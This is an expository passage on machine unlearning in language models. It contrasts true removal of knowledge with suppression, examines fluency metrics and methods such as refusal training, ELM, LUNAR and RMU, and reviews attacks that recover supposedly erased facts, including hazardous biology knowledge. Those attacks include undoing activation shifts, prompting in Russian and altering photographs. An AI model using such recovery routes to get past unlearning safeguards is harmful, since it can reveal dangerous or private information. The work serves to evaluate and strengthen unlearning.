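# Fluent Output After Unlearning as a Sign of Hidden Knowledge in Language Models

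## Unlearning, removal and suppression, and what fluent output could show

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its knowledge is spread across billions of numerical weights, so nobody can look up where a fact is stored and delete it. Developers could train a new model on the same data minus the unwanted part, but for a large model that costs far too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead start with the finished model and usually train it a little further. They use a forget set, which contains the texts or facts the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains those on which it should behave as before.

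After some unlearning methods, a model still responds to questions about the forget set in ordinary prose, either refusing politely or giving a different answer. After others, its output is degenerate, meaning repetitive, garbled or empty. It is natural to suspect that the fluent model still holds the knowledge and merely no longer outputs it.

The demand for unlearning comes from legal and safety concerns. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, count it among the main legal reasons for unlearning, along with copyright disputes such as the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. For safety, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024),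 in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning offers more protection, because a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge can't provide it even when jailbroken.

That argument only works if the knowledge is gone. Researchers disagree about whether other uses of unlearning also require removal. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, argue that blocking the output is enough to prevent verbatim copying of protected text, but that hazardous knowledge must be truly forgotten. Ren and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that data-protection law may require real removal, while controlling the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues have the better case for models whose weights anyone can download, since a determined user has plenty of time to retrain such a model.

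### Removal and suppression

The classical standard for unlearning, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) state it in *Position*, requires the unlearned model to be approximately indistinguishable from a reference model trained from scratch on the training data D without the forget set F. The reference model shows how a model behaves when it never learned F. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Ignorance* that almost nobody can afford to build one for knowledge picked up in pretraining, the long first phase of training on web-scale text.

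Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define something narrower, which concerns a single fact and the weights alone. Their example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. Imagine, though, that a coin toss had settled the year and that every training text gave whichever year came up. Call the answer Y and the trained weights θ, which depend on Y because the texts did. Call the unlearning procedure U. Removal then means

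I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If a fair coin toss decides between two years, the result has one bit of uncertainty, and a model that reliably gives the right year contains that bit. After removal, the weights contain none of that information, so someone with every weight and unlimited computing power could do no better than guess.

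No later procedure can recover the year from the weights either. Prompting, reading internal states and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) all operate on the weights, and an operation cannot produce information about Y that its inputs lack. A procedure can restore the year only by bringing it in from outside, for instance by fine-tuning on a text that states it.

A model can fail this criterion even if it never gives the right answer. Suppose an unlearning method pushes down the probability of "1948" until the model always picks 1949. Had the coin landed the other way, the same method would have made the model always pick 1948. The weights still vary predictably with the answer, so they retain the full bit, and a reader can recover it by inverting the model's output. A model that has truly lost the fact is right about half the time on a two-way question.

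Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to facts that nobody could guess. For example, general knowledge is enough to tell that the WHO was not founded a million years ago, and no sensible unlearning method would try to remove that knowledge.

In suppression, the weights still carry the information (I(U(θ); Y) is above zero), but the model does not normally express it. A method may also destroy only part of the information, which Shankar and colleagues treat as a separate level, "representation-level attenuation", between behavioural suppression and true forgetting.

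Nobody can compute the mutual information for a real model, because that would take many training runs in worlds with different facts. Testers instead try to recover a fact by means that did not supply it. Success shows that the fact was suppressed, but failure could mean either that the fact is gone or that the attack was too weak. Deeb and Roger, who built a fine-tuning test of this kind, grant that passing it does not guarantee removal.

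Removal also differs from matching the reference model. Overwriting every weight with random numbers would satisfy the mutual-information criterion for every fact, but the resulting model would output noise. The reference model lacks knowledge of the forget set but still performs well on everything else.

The literature's labels are little help in telling whether a method removes knowledge or hides it. Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intend. They class gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, as "removal-intended" unlearning, and training on refusals or wrong answers as "suppression-intended". Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent as suppression, because it acts on the probability of certain outputs. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) likewise uses "suppression-based" for methods that lower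 the probability of the forget-set text, and contrasts them with "refusal-based" ones. These labels describe a method's aim or mechanism and are not findings about what the weights still hold. A reader who mistakes the aim for the result will conclude that gradient ascent removes knowledge and refusal training hides it.

### One question, four answers

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented a set of authors so that researchers could teach a model facts about them and then try to take the facts away. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. An unlearned model might respond in any of these ways:

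| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct | Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is historical fiction. |
| Fluent refusal | I'm not certain about that. |
| Fluent wrong answer | Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is romance. |
| Degenerate text | Carmen Montenegro's running running running |

The correct answer, the refusal and the wrong answer use wording from the benchmark's material. The degenerate line is made up, but it is based on a real case in which an unlearned copy of Llama-2-7B was asked about another fictional author, began a sentence and then produced "running running running".

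Only the correct answer reveals much about the weights, and even that could be a lucky guess, since historical fiction is a common genre. A model might refuse because it has lost the fact, or because it still has the fact but has learned to decline. A single wrong answer is also consistent with either explanation, but a model that avoids historical fiction under every phrasing, more consistently than chance would predict, shows that it still has the fact. The degenerate line shows that the model can no longer write normally on this subject, but not whether it still has the fact.

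### Three claims that run together

The suspicion about fluent models contains three claims:

1. Fluent output on forget-set prompts is evidence that the model suppresses the knowledge.
2. Training a model for fluency causes suppression, where the same method without that training would have removed the knowledge.
3. Methods that yield degenerate text remove more than methods that yield fluent text.

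Showing that fluent output is evidence of hidden knowledge takes different data from showing that rewarding fluency causes knowledge to survive. The first requires only a correlation across models, which could exist without a causal link. For example, developers who reward fluent answers may also tend to change the weights gently, and the gentle change could explain both the fluency and the surviving knowledge. Establishing the cause requires running one method on the same data at the same strength, with and without the term that rewards fluency, and then measuring what knowledge comes back.

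The claim about degenerate text follows arithmetically from the claim about evidence. If fluent models suppress knowledge more often than unlearned models in general, degenerate models must suppress it less often. Finding that degenerate models suppress knowledge just as often as fluent ones would therefore refute both claims. Such a finding is quite conceivable, because a method that scrambles only the late steps of computation, where the model selects its next word, could garble the text and leave the facts intact in earlier layers.

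### Why ignorance is fluent too

Fluency alone cannot be a sign of suppression, because the reference model is also fluent. A model whose training data never mentioned Carmen Montenegro will still respond coherently to a prompt that names her, either by declining to answer or by writing a sentence that gives a plausible genre.

Results from Maini and colleagues fit this. They scored Llama-2-7B with ROUGE, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer's wording reappears in the model's answer. The model scored 0.36 before training on any of the invented authors and 0.98 afterwards. It could not have known the facts before training, so the initial overlap must come from on-topic sentences that share names and phrasing with the right answers. Yoon and colleagues note that this matters for evaluation, because a blanket refusal can push ROUGE towards zero and so move the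 model away from the retrained reference.

Some researchers therefore make fluency part of the goal. *ReLearn* (2025) argues that an unlearned model should behave as if it had never been exposed to the knowledge, so it must forget, stay relevant to the question and write fluently. By that standard, degenerate text is a visible failure whether or not the information has been removed.

How much fluency can still tell a tester is a question for Bayes' rule. Take 200 unlearned models, with all numbers here invented. In 100 of them the knowledge is suppressed, and the other 100 are truly ignorant. Let 90 of the suppressed models be fluent, and vary the number of ignorant models that are fluent:

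| Fluent, of 100 suppressed | Fluent, of 100 ignorant | Fluent models that are suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| 90 | 90 | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| 90 | 100 | 90 of 190 (47%) |

Suppose a tester puts the chance of suppression at 50% before reading any output, and 90 of 100 suppressed models are fluent. If only 30 of 100 ignorant models are fluent, a fluent answer raises that chance to 75%. If 90 are fluent, the chance stays at 50%. If all 100 are fluent, as one would expect of reference models, the chance falls very slightly. A fluent answer multiplies the odds of suppression by the suppressed models' fluency rate divided by the ignorant models' rate, here 90/30, 90/90 or 90/100. Fluency is therefore evidence of suppression only to the extent that suppressed models are fluent more often than truly ignorant ones.

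The starting odds also matter. Suppose 180 of the 200 models are suppressed and 20 are ignorant, with the fluency rates in the table's top row. Then 162 suppressed models and 6 ignorant ones are fluent, so fluency raises the chance of suppression from 90% to 96%. Real starting odds may be similar. Shankar and colleagues reviewed three families of unlearning methods and found that none achieved true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. That standard is harder to meet than losing one fact, but the finding suggests that a tester should expect suppression before reading any output, and fluent prose would then change that expectation only slightly.

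Which row is realistic depends on how models come to lack knowledge. Models trained from the start on filtered data belong near the bottom. The top row is realistic only if the methods that really remove knowledge also tend to damage the prose. If current methods do this, fluency is informative, but it would stop being informative once someone built a method that removes knowledge without damaging the prose.

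### The benchmarks and the measure of fluency

The TOFU benchmark has 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the model learns the facts in a short fine-tuning run, training a reference model takes only one more such run, on the retain set alone. The benchmark compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model each favour true answers over false ones, and a statistical test checks whether the two patterns differ. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish may give equally tiny probabilities to true and false answers and so score well on forgetting. They rely on a separate score for general usefulness to catch such models.

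WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *ICCU* (2026) reports that it has 1,273 questions. Each has four choices, so guessing scores 25%, and the questions cover knowledge adjacent to hazardous knowledge rather than the most dangerous material. Li and colleagues infer that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference fails if the knowledge is only suppressed, and the benchmark has no reference model for checking it.

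Two further tests measure damage to a model's other abilities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A lower score after unlearning means the method has damaged unrelated knowledge. MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), tests conversation and instruction following with 80 multi-turn questions. A strong language model grades the answers, on a scale of 1 to 10 according to *GATEAU* (2024). Neither test shows how a model writes when a prompt is about material in the forget set.

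In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) measure fluency with reverse perplexity. They prompt the unlearned model with WMDP questions, let it write up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and have a second model, Llama3.1-8B, score the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the scoring model gives to each token. A value of 4 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers read low values as fluency.

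Reverse perplexity, a measure of fluency, reveals little about what a model knows. The paper that introduced Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) compares it with the older Who's Harry Potter method for unlearning the Harry Potter books in Llama-2-7B Chat. Both unlearned models had a reverse perplexity of 3.4, close to the original's 3.6, but their scores on four-choice questions about the books differed by about 20 points. The original model scored 66.4%, the Who's Harry Potter model 58.6% and the ELM model 38.3%. Even the ELM model's lower score doesn't show whether the knowledge is still in its weights.

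A worse problem with perplexity is that repetition lowers it. If a text repeats a single word, the scoring model soon assigns a high probability to each new copy. In an invented example where the first 5 tokens have a probability of 1% each and the next 95 have a probability of 98% each, the perplexity of this useless text is about 1.3. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) repeated whole texts two, three and four times and found that perplexity fell with each added repeat. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), which scored text with the same Llama3.1-8B, found that perplexity did not track coherence and attributed this to repetitive output. In a small set of sample continuations in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a string of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities.

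Gandikota and colleagues also tested RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes a model's internal states towards a random direction on forget-set text. On Zephyr-7B, RMU raised reverse perplexity from 6.0 to 24.8, as one would expect of garbled output. On Llama3-8B it lowered the value from 9.1 to 4.1, which would suggest that the unlearned model was more fluent than the original. But that model's MMLU score fell from 62.1% to 40.1%, and its MT-Bench score from 5.6 to 3.9. The most likely explanation for the low reverse perplexity is repetitive text. ELM's value on Llama3-8B, 4.5, is also below the original's and should be read with the same caution. A low reverse perplexity is good evidence of fluency only if someone has also read the output or counted the repeats.

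## Training objectives that keep answers fluent

Every unlearning method that trains the model works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the intended behaviour. Fluency-preserving objectives build into that loss a coherent replacement for the forgotten answer, such as a refusal, a different answer, or what a less informed writer would have written. The choice of replacement matters less for hidden knowledge than which parts of the model the loss leaves out, because training changes those parts only as a side effect.

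### Training towards refusals

The simplest design swaps every answer in the forget set for a refusal. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) includes it as a comparison method on TOFU, with "I don't know" in place of each answer. Maini and colleagues supply a list of more varied replies, such as "My databases don't cover that information." For a question q and a refusal r, the loss is

−log p(r | q),

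which falls to zero as the probability of the refusal approaches 1.

This formula does not include the true answer. Making a refusal more probable leaves less probability for all other replies, but the loss does not depend on how the remainder is divided among them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Carmen Montenegro's genre as historical fiction, the right answer, with probability 0.8, romance with 0.1 and something else with 0.1. After training, it refuses with probability 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 in the old proportions: 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001. The loss is now about 0.01, close to the minimum, yet anyone who rules out refusals still gets the right genre 80% of the time.

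Refusal training also never computes the loss at the point where the model would state the fact, such as right after "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is", because every training reply is a refusal from its first word.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does bring the true answer into the loss. It trains on pairs of replies to one question, here a preferred refusal r and a rejected true answer a, and compares the model's probabilities p with those of a frozen copy of the original, p₀:

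−log σ( β · [ log p(r|q)/p₀(r|q) − log p(a|q)/p₀(a|q) ] )

The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls if the refusal becomes more likely than it was or if the true answer becomes less likely. DPO therefore trains the model directly against the true answer, but only in the wording that the forget set uses.

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* compares both on RWKU, a benchmark about 200 real public figures. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plain refusal training cut accuracy on the forget questions from 92% to 52%, and DPO towards refusals cut it to 45%. Accuracy on the retain questions also fell, from 92% to 74% and 69% respectively. The refusal methods did this damage mainly on question-and-answer items, which the paper attributes to refusals spreading to unrelated questions. If that is right, much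 of the knowledge that seems lost from the retain set is only suppressed.

Newer work on refusal methods focuses on which prompts trigger the refusal. *RULE* (2025) trains refusals on two kinds of query, fill-in-the-blank prompts that resemble the original training text and direct questions about it, and relies on reinforcement learning to extend the behaviour to paraphrases and indirect references. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trains models to give the fixed reply "No idea" and finds that "Don't know that" works as well. The refusals sometimes spread to harmless questions near the forgotten topics. In tests on 4,000 such questions, the answers were refusals or repeated refusal words 4.2% of the time, ranging from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain.

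### Training towards other answers

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) introduced an early and influential method. It estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict at each word, and trained the model to predict that instead. Eldan and Russinovich had two objections to running training in reverse. First, if a passage reads "Hello. My name is Harry", reversed training mostly damages the model's grasp of "my name is". Second, if reversed training makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model will switch to "Hermione".

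They estimated the missing predictions in two ways. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it lean even harder towards Harry Potter. Words whose scores rose in this reinforced copy are probably specific to the books, so the method marks them down:

generic = baseline − α · max(0, reinforced − baseline)

Each term is a list of scores, one per possible next word, and α is a positive constant. Eldan and Russinovich also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with bland replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They trained the model to make roughly the same predictions on the original text as the baseline model made on the bland version.

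Within 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, while "the" rose from 9% to 57%. The new model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director when asked who he is.

Eldan and Russinovich saw the risk of a superficial change. They rejected giving the word "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon", because a user could swap the names in the prompt and swap them back in the reply. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. However, their loss measures only next-word predictions on English passages from the books, and the link remained elsewhere. The model kept most of its accuracy on four-choice questions about the books, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian brought out Harry Potter facts very easily.

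Later methods, such as ReLearn, train on whole substitute answers. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) samples five alternatives per question from the model itself, which keeps the substitutes close to the way the model normally writes. Other implementations make up false facts separately for each training text, so the texts can contradict one another. For example, Stephen King might be born in Beijing in one text and in London in another. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* found that nearly half the pairs of invented texts pulled the model's weights in opposite directions, compared with fewer than 10% of the pairs of true texts.

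That conflict damages knowledge the model should keep. The same paper divides the accuracy lost on the retain set by the accuracy lost on the forget set, so a ratio above 1 means that the model lost more of what it should keep than of what it should forget. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 1.30 for training on invented passages, 0.61 for the method that samples its own alternatives, 0.44 for plain refusal training and 0.28 for gradient ascent.

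Substitute answers also carry a risk that refusals do not. If the training set never contains the true answer, the model can learn to avoid it, and someone can then infer the fact from which answer the model consistently avoids.

### LUNAR: redirecting activations

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) computes its loss on activations, the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, rather than on the output text. Many models already decline some prompts that are harmful or that ask about something that doesn't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. LUNAR moves the activations for forget-set questions into the region where the activations for those declined prompts lie.

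The method first averages a layer's activations over the declined prompts and over the forget set, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a vector r. Then it trains the layer. With a₀(x) for the original activation on prompt x, a(x) for the new one and c for the strength of the shift, *TULIP* (2026) writes the loss as

average over forget set of ‖a(x) − a₀(x) − c·r‖ + average over retain set of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖.

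The first term trains for a shift of c·r on forget-set prompts, and the second trains for no shift on retain-set prompts. Usually only one matrix in one layer changes: the down-projection, the last step of the block where researchers think models store many of their facts. Shen and colleagues choose the layer where the replies are most like a plain statement of inability and least like an objection about harm.

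It is possible to work out what the trained matrix W has to do. Its inputs come from earlier layers, which stay frozen. For a forget-set input h, the change ΔW must add c·r, and for a retain-set input it must add nothing. The smallest change that does both is

ΔW = c · r · uᵀ,

where u is a direction chosen so that uᵀh is about 1 on forget-set inputs and about 0 on the others. In words, u detects the topic and r produces the refusal.

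Such a change removes very little. The earlier layers keep their weights, so any fact they encode is still in the model. Adding a fixed vector can also be undone by subtracting it, which restores the original activation.

Shen and colleagues tried this subtraction, and it mostly failed. They applied LUNAR to the top few layers and used ROUGE to measure word overlap with the true answers. After the subtraction, the overlap was 0.000 on Llama2-7B and 0.160 on Qwen2-7B. Skipping the edited layers gave 0.117 on Llama2-7B, and storing the weights at lower precision gave 0.167. They suggest that the subtraction doesn't restore the original activations because training never brings the loss quite to zero. If so, the protection comes from imprecise training, and a better estimate of the shift would defeat it. A later independent attack on a single-layer version did recover answers by undoing the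 shift.

LUNAR trains a model to say fluently that it lacks the information, which a model that never learned the information does not always do. One test question asks for the date of a contract between two invented companies. LUNAR's model answers that it cannot determine the date, while the reference model, which was not trained on the contract, confidently gives a wrong date. Shen and colleagues score methods by their distance from zero overlap on the forget set and full overlap on the retain set, so lower scores are better. On Llama2-7B, LUNAR scores 7.8 and the reference model 34.1. The measure therefore favours a clean refusal over the behaviour of a model that never learned the information.

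### ELM: matching a less expert writer

Gandikota and colleagues designed ELM around the idea that a language model can judge its own text. Adding the words "written by an expert in this field" before a passage makes technical continuations more probable, while adding "written by a novice" makes them less probable. The ratio of a continuation's probabilities under the two labels therefore measures how expert it is, without a separate classifier.

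ELM uses the ratio to define a target distribution. For a possible continuation x,

P*(x) ∝ P(x) · ( P(x | novice) / P(x | expert) )^η.

P is the original model, and η sets the strength. Gandikota and colleagues want to multiply P(x) by the odds that x came from a novice rather than an expert. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the ratio above times a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

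Take one step with three possible next words, η = 1 and invented probabilities. Word A is the technical term.

| Word | Base | Expert | Novice | Base × novice ÷ expert | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The products add up to 1.75, and dividing each by that sum gives the target. Word A, the technical term, drops from the most likely word to an unlikely one, with a probability even lower than the novice's 0.2. Raising η strengthens this effect. At η = 2, the target probabilities are about 0.004, 0.25 and 0.75. Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500, at which word C takes practically all the probability even though the base model gave it only 0.1. At that strength, the target barely resembles a novice's predictions. It favours whichever word most sharply distinguishes novices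 from experts, which may be one reason why the text can become incoherent.

Training uses three losses. The erase loss pulls the model's prediction towards the target at every position in passages from the forget set (5,000 passages for biology), so it covers the places where facts appear, which refusal training misses. The retain loss pulls predictions on other text towards those of the original model.

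The fluency loss uses text that the model generates itself. Gandikota and colleagues take a prompt from the forget set and append a stock reply like "Let's change the topic to something more fun and interesting". They let the reweighted model continue the text, then train on the continuation. All three losses change only small add-on matrices, which are in layers 4 to 7 for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B.

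Here are the results on Zephyr-7B, including versions of ELM with one loss removed.

| Version | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| ELM without erase loss | 64.8 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| ELM without retain loss | 24.3 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| ELM without fluency loss | 27.6 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| RMU | 30.5 | 57.5 | 24.8 |

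ELM and RMU, which scrambles internal states, lower WMDP-Bio scores to almost the same level, but ELM's text has far lower perplexity under the scoring model. When ELM is trained without its fluency loss term, this advantage disappears and the output turns to gibberish.

In the row without the fluency loss, WMDP-Bio falls by a further 2 points, which is little more than noise on a test of this size. The effect is bigger in a second run, on Llama3-8B. With the fluency loss at its normal weight, WMDP-Bio was 37% and reverse perplexity was 7.9. At half weight the figures were 34% and 8.3, and with the loss switched off they were 28% and 22.3, while MMLU barely changed. Training for fluency did leave this model better at answering the hazardous questions. But the scores measure only what each version expresses, and a model that produces gibberish about biology may also be bad at picking the right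 option on a biology question. Showing whether training for fluency causes suppression would also require a recovery test on the models trained with and without the fluency loss.

In larger models the fluency loss is unnecessary. After unlearning with ELM, Qwen2.5-32B scored 33.1% on WMDP-Bio with the loss and 32.7% without it, and reverse perplexity was 4.8 and 5.1. On Llama3-70B, reverse perplexity was 4.8 with the loss and 4.3 without it. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models evaluate text more precisely, so the erase loss alone gives them a coherent target. A large model that is fluent after unlearning may therefore not have been explicitly trained for fluency.

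### How fluent ELM's text is

On Llama3-8B-Instruct the perplexity ranking reverses. RMU scores 3.0, the original model 3.6 and ELM 7.4, so by this measure ELM writes the worst text. But repetition can also produce a low score, and so can a failure to forget. RMU still answered 46.2% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly on this model, against 32.2% for ELM, and ordinary biology text following a biology question has low perplexity. A sudden change of subject raises perplexity even if every sentence is grammatical. Reverse perplexity doesn't distinguish garbled text from irrelevant text, and it doesn't measure whether the reply is relevant to the question.

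Samples from Zephyr-7B after unlearning with ELM are often irrelevant. When the model was asked about a viral protein, its answer drifted to television and video games, and a question on another virology topic produced a page of inspirational quotations.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, found the same in their own runs and note that ELM "frequently drifts off-topic" even after harmless prompts. Given the start of a sentence on how viruses replicate, one ELM model produced "blah blah blah" and a statement that it would discuss "[insert random topic here]" instead. A strong language model graded fluency from 0 to 2. On biology prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, the original model scored 1.24, RMU 0.56 and ELM 0.25. On cybersecurity prompts with the same model, ELM scored higher than RMU, at 0.99 against 0.68. Ashuach and colleagues were promoting a rival method and chose ELM's settings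 by accuracy, not fluency, so other settings might have produced better prose. Still, a method that counts as fluent in one paper can produce nearly degenerate text in another, so any comparison of fluent with degenerate methods has to check the actual output.

### ELM's evidence of removal

Gandikota and colleagues measured more than the multiple-choice score. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal states, at each layer of Zephyr-7B. On the ELM model, the probes stayed near chance at every layer. The researchers also ran an automatic search for a 20-token string that, added to a prompt, would make the model discuss the erased subject. The search succeeded on the original model within 200 steps but had found nothing on the ELM model after more than 5,000.

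This is better evidence than most papers on fluent methods offer, and it counts against the idea that ELM only adds a polite refusal and leaves the knowledge intact. But a linear probe can miss information that a more flexible decoder would find. The probes were also near chance on the RMU model, so they give no evidence that the fluent method leaves more hidden knowledge than the garbling one. The search for a token string tests only whether a prompt can elicit the knowledge, and weights can hold knowledge that no prompt elicits. Gandikota and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on the forget texts partly restored the WMDP-Bio score.

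### Why such losses might favour suppression

There is a general argument for expecting suppression from all these methods. A model could satisfy them with a switch, made of a detector that recognises the forgotten topic and a rule that changes the reply when the detector fires. Let g(x) be 1 when prompt x is on the topic and 0 otherwise, and let s be the substitute behaviour. The switched model is

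p(y | x) = (1 − g(x)) · p₀(y | x) + g(x) · s(y | x).

A model that still has the knowledge could behave exactly like the original model p₀ on retain-set prompts and produce exactly the target output s on forget-set prompts. A loss that depends only on outputs would have the same value for this model as for one that has lost the knowledge and gives the same replies, so the loss doesn't favour removing the knowledge.

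*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) uses instructions and filters to switch a model's answers without changing its weights. On TOFU, the system gives either the correct answer, word for word, or a fixed reply, depending on the filter. In the Harry Potter examples, Llama-2-7B-chat outputs a claim that it has never heard of Hagrid's magical creatures.

The two outcomes may not be equally likely even when their losses are equal, because training starts from a model that has the knowledge, and adding a switch may take only a small change. LUNAR, for example, changes a single matrix. ELM's fluency data come close to giving the model examples of a switch, since they pair prompts on the erased topic with an announced change of subject. One ELM reply breaks off by saying the matter "sounds too dangerous to pursue". A model that had never been trained on the subject would have no grounds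 for saying this, so the model still recognises the topic as dangerous, though it could do so without retaining the details.

The argument also applies when the output is not fluent. Gradient ascent only trains the model to give the true answer a low probability. The model can do that by switching to gibberish, just as it can satisfy refusal training by switching to refusals. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that lower the probability of chosen answers. It argues that these methods confuse forgetting particular words with removing the knowledge, and that the probability taken from those words can go to any others, which produces gibberish and invented facts.

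Yang and colleagues propose a loss on the whole distribution of next words. They measure what they call its free energy, E = −T · log Σ exp(z/T), where z runs over the model's raw scores for all possible words and T is a constant. High energy is meant to indicate that the model has no confident answer. But the energy is a function of outputs, so a switch can raise it. It is also an unreliable measure of confidence in principle, because subtracting the same amount from every raw score raises the energy without changing any probability.

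Losses on internal states can also be met without removing the facts from the weights. LUNAR sets the activations at the layers it edits, and RMU scrambles those at its chosen layer. A detector that acts at or before that layer can satisfy either loss.

Requiring fluency could narrow the range of solutions open to training. If a loss ignores what the model writes about a topic, training can damage whatever parts of the model process that topic, and some facts may be lost with them. A fluency term rules out much of that damage, which is a reason to expect somewhat more suppression from fluent methods. The switch argument seems at first to give a much stronger reason, but on its own it predicts suppression from nearly every current method.

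### Training forgetting and refusal separately

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, worry that refusal can hide intact knowledge. They work with models that read images and text, on a benchmark of invented people with photographs and biographies. One part of their training lowers the probability of the exact words that carry the fact, such as a person's name. A second part trains the model to refuse by imitating a frozen copy of itself that is told in its instructions that it has no information about the person. The method blocks the forgotten words from the copy's predictions because the model might otherwise relearn them.

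To check whether a refusal was hiding knowledge, they also compared the probabilities the model gives to the four option letters, which leaves it no way to decline. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 forget-set questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy with no refusal allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Original, told to answer "I don't know" | 0 | 43.3 |
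| Original, with an added refusal vector | 0 | 45.8 |
| Trained without the forgetting part | 42.5 | 50.0 |
| Trained without the refusal part | 53.3 | 58.3 |
| Trained with both | 5.0 | 15.8 |

The second row is certainly a case of suppression, because the weights are unchanged. The model refuses every question, but when it cannot refuse, it picks the right option far more often than chance. The instruction also lowered forced-choice accuracy by about 21 points without removing any knowledge, so a drop of that size on a multiple-choice test does not prove removal.

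In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the forgetting part alone left forced-choice accuracy at 58.3%, close to the original, and accuracy fell only when the forgetting and refusal parts were combined. Teaching the refusal therefore contributed to the apparent forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that the forgetting part removes the preference for the true answer while the refusal part makes the model decline politely, but these two jobs are less separate than the design suggests.

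The combined score of 15.8% is below chance, which could mean that the model has learned to avoid the truth. To check for this, Chen and colleagues moved each answer through all four positions, and accuracy came to 27.7%. A rule such as "always take the model's last choice" did no better than guessing. With these questions and photographs, the forced choice gives no usable sign of the facts.

The benchmark has a second set of questions about the same forgotten people, with new wording and altered photographs. The fully trained model scored 40.0% on this set in normal use, compared with 5.0% on the original set and 60.8% for the model before unlearning. Rewording alone cannot explain the gap, because the model scored only 3.9% on paraphrased questions with the original photographs. The altered photographs probably did not trigger the detection the model had learned. The gap was smaller on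 Qwen3-VL-4B, at 7.5% against 1.7%, and fell in between on LLaVA-1.5-7B, at 35.8% against 19.2%. A different picture of the same face could not restore lost facts, so the models must still have held some of them after unlearning.

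## Methods that produce degenerate text

Some unlearning losses lower the probability of the text to be forgotten, or disturb the internal states it produces, without rewarding any replacement. The model's output is then often broken, which can easily be mistaken for evidence that it no longer knows the subject.

### Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO

Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, lowers

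log p(y | x),

averaged over the forget set, where x is a prompt and y is the answer or continuation that the model should lose. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, point out that this loss has no floor. The logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so training never reaches a point where it is finished.

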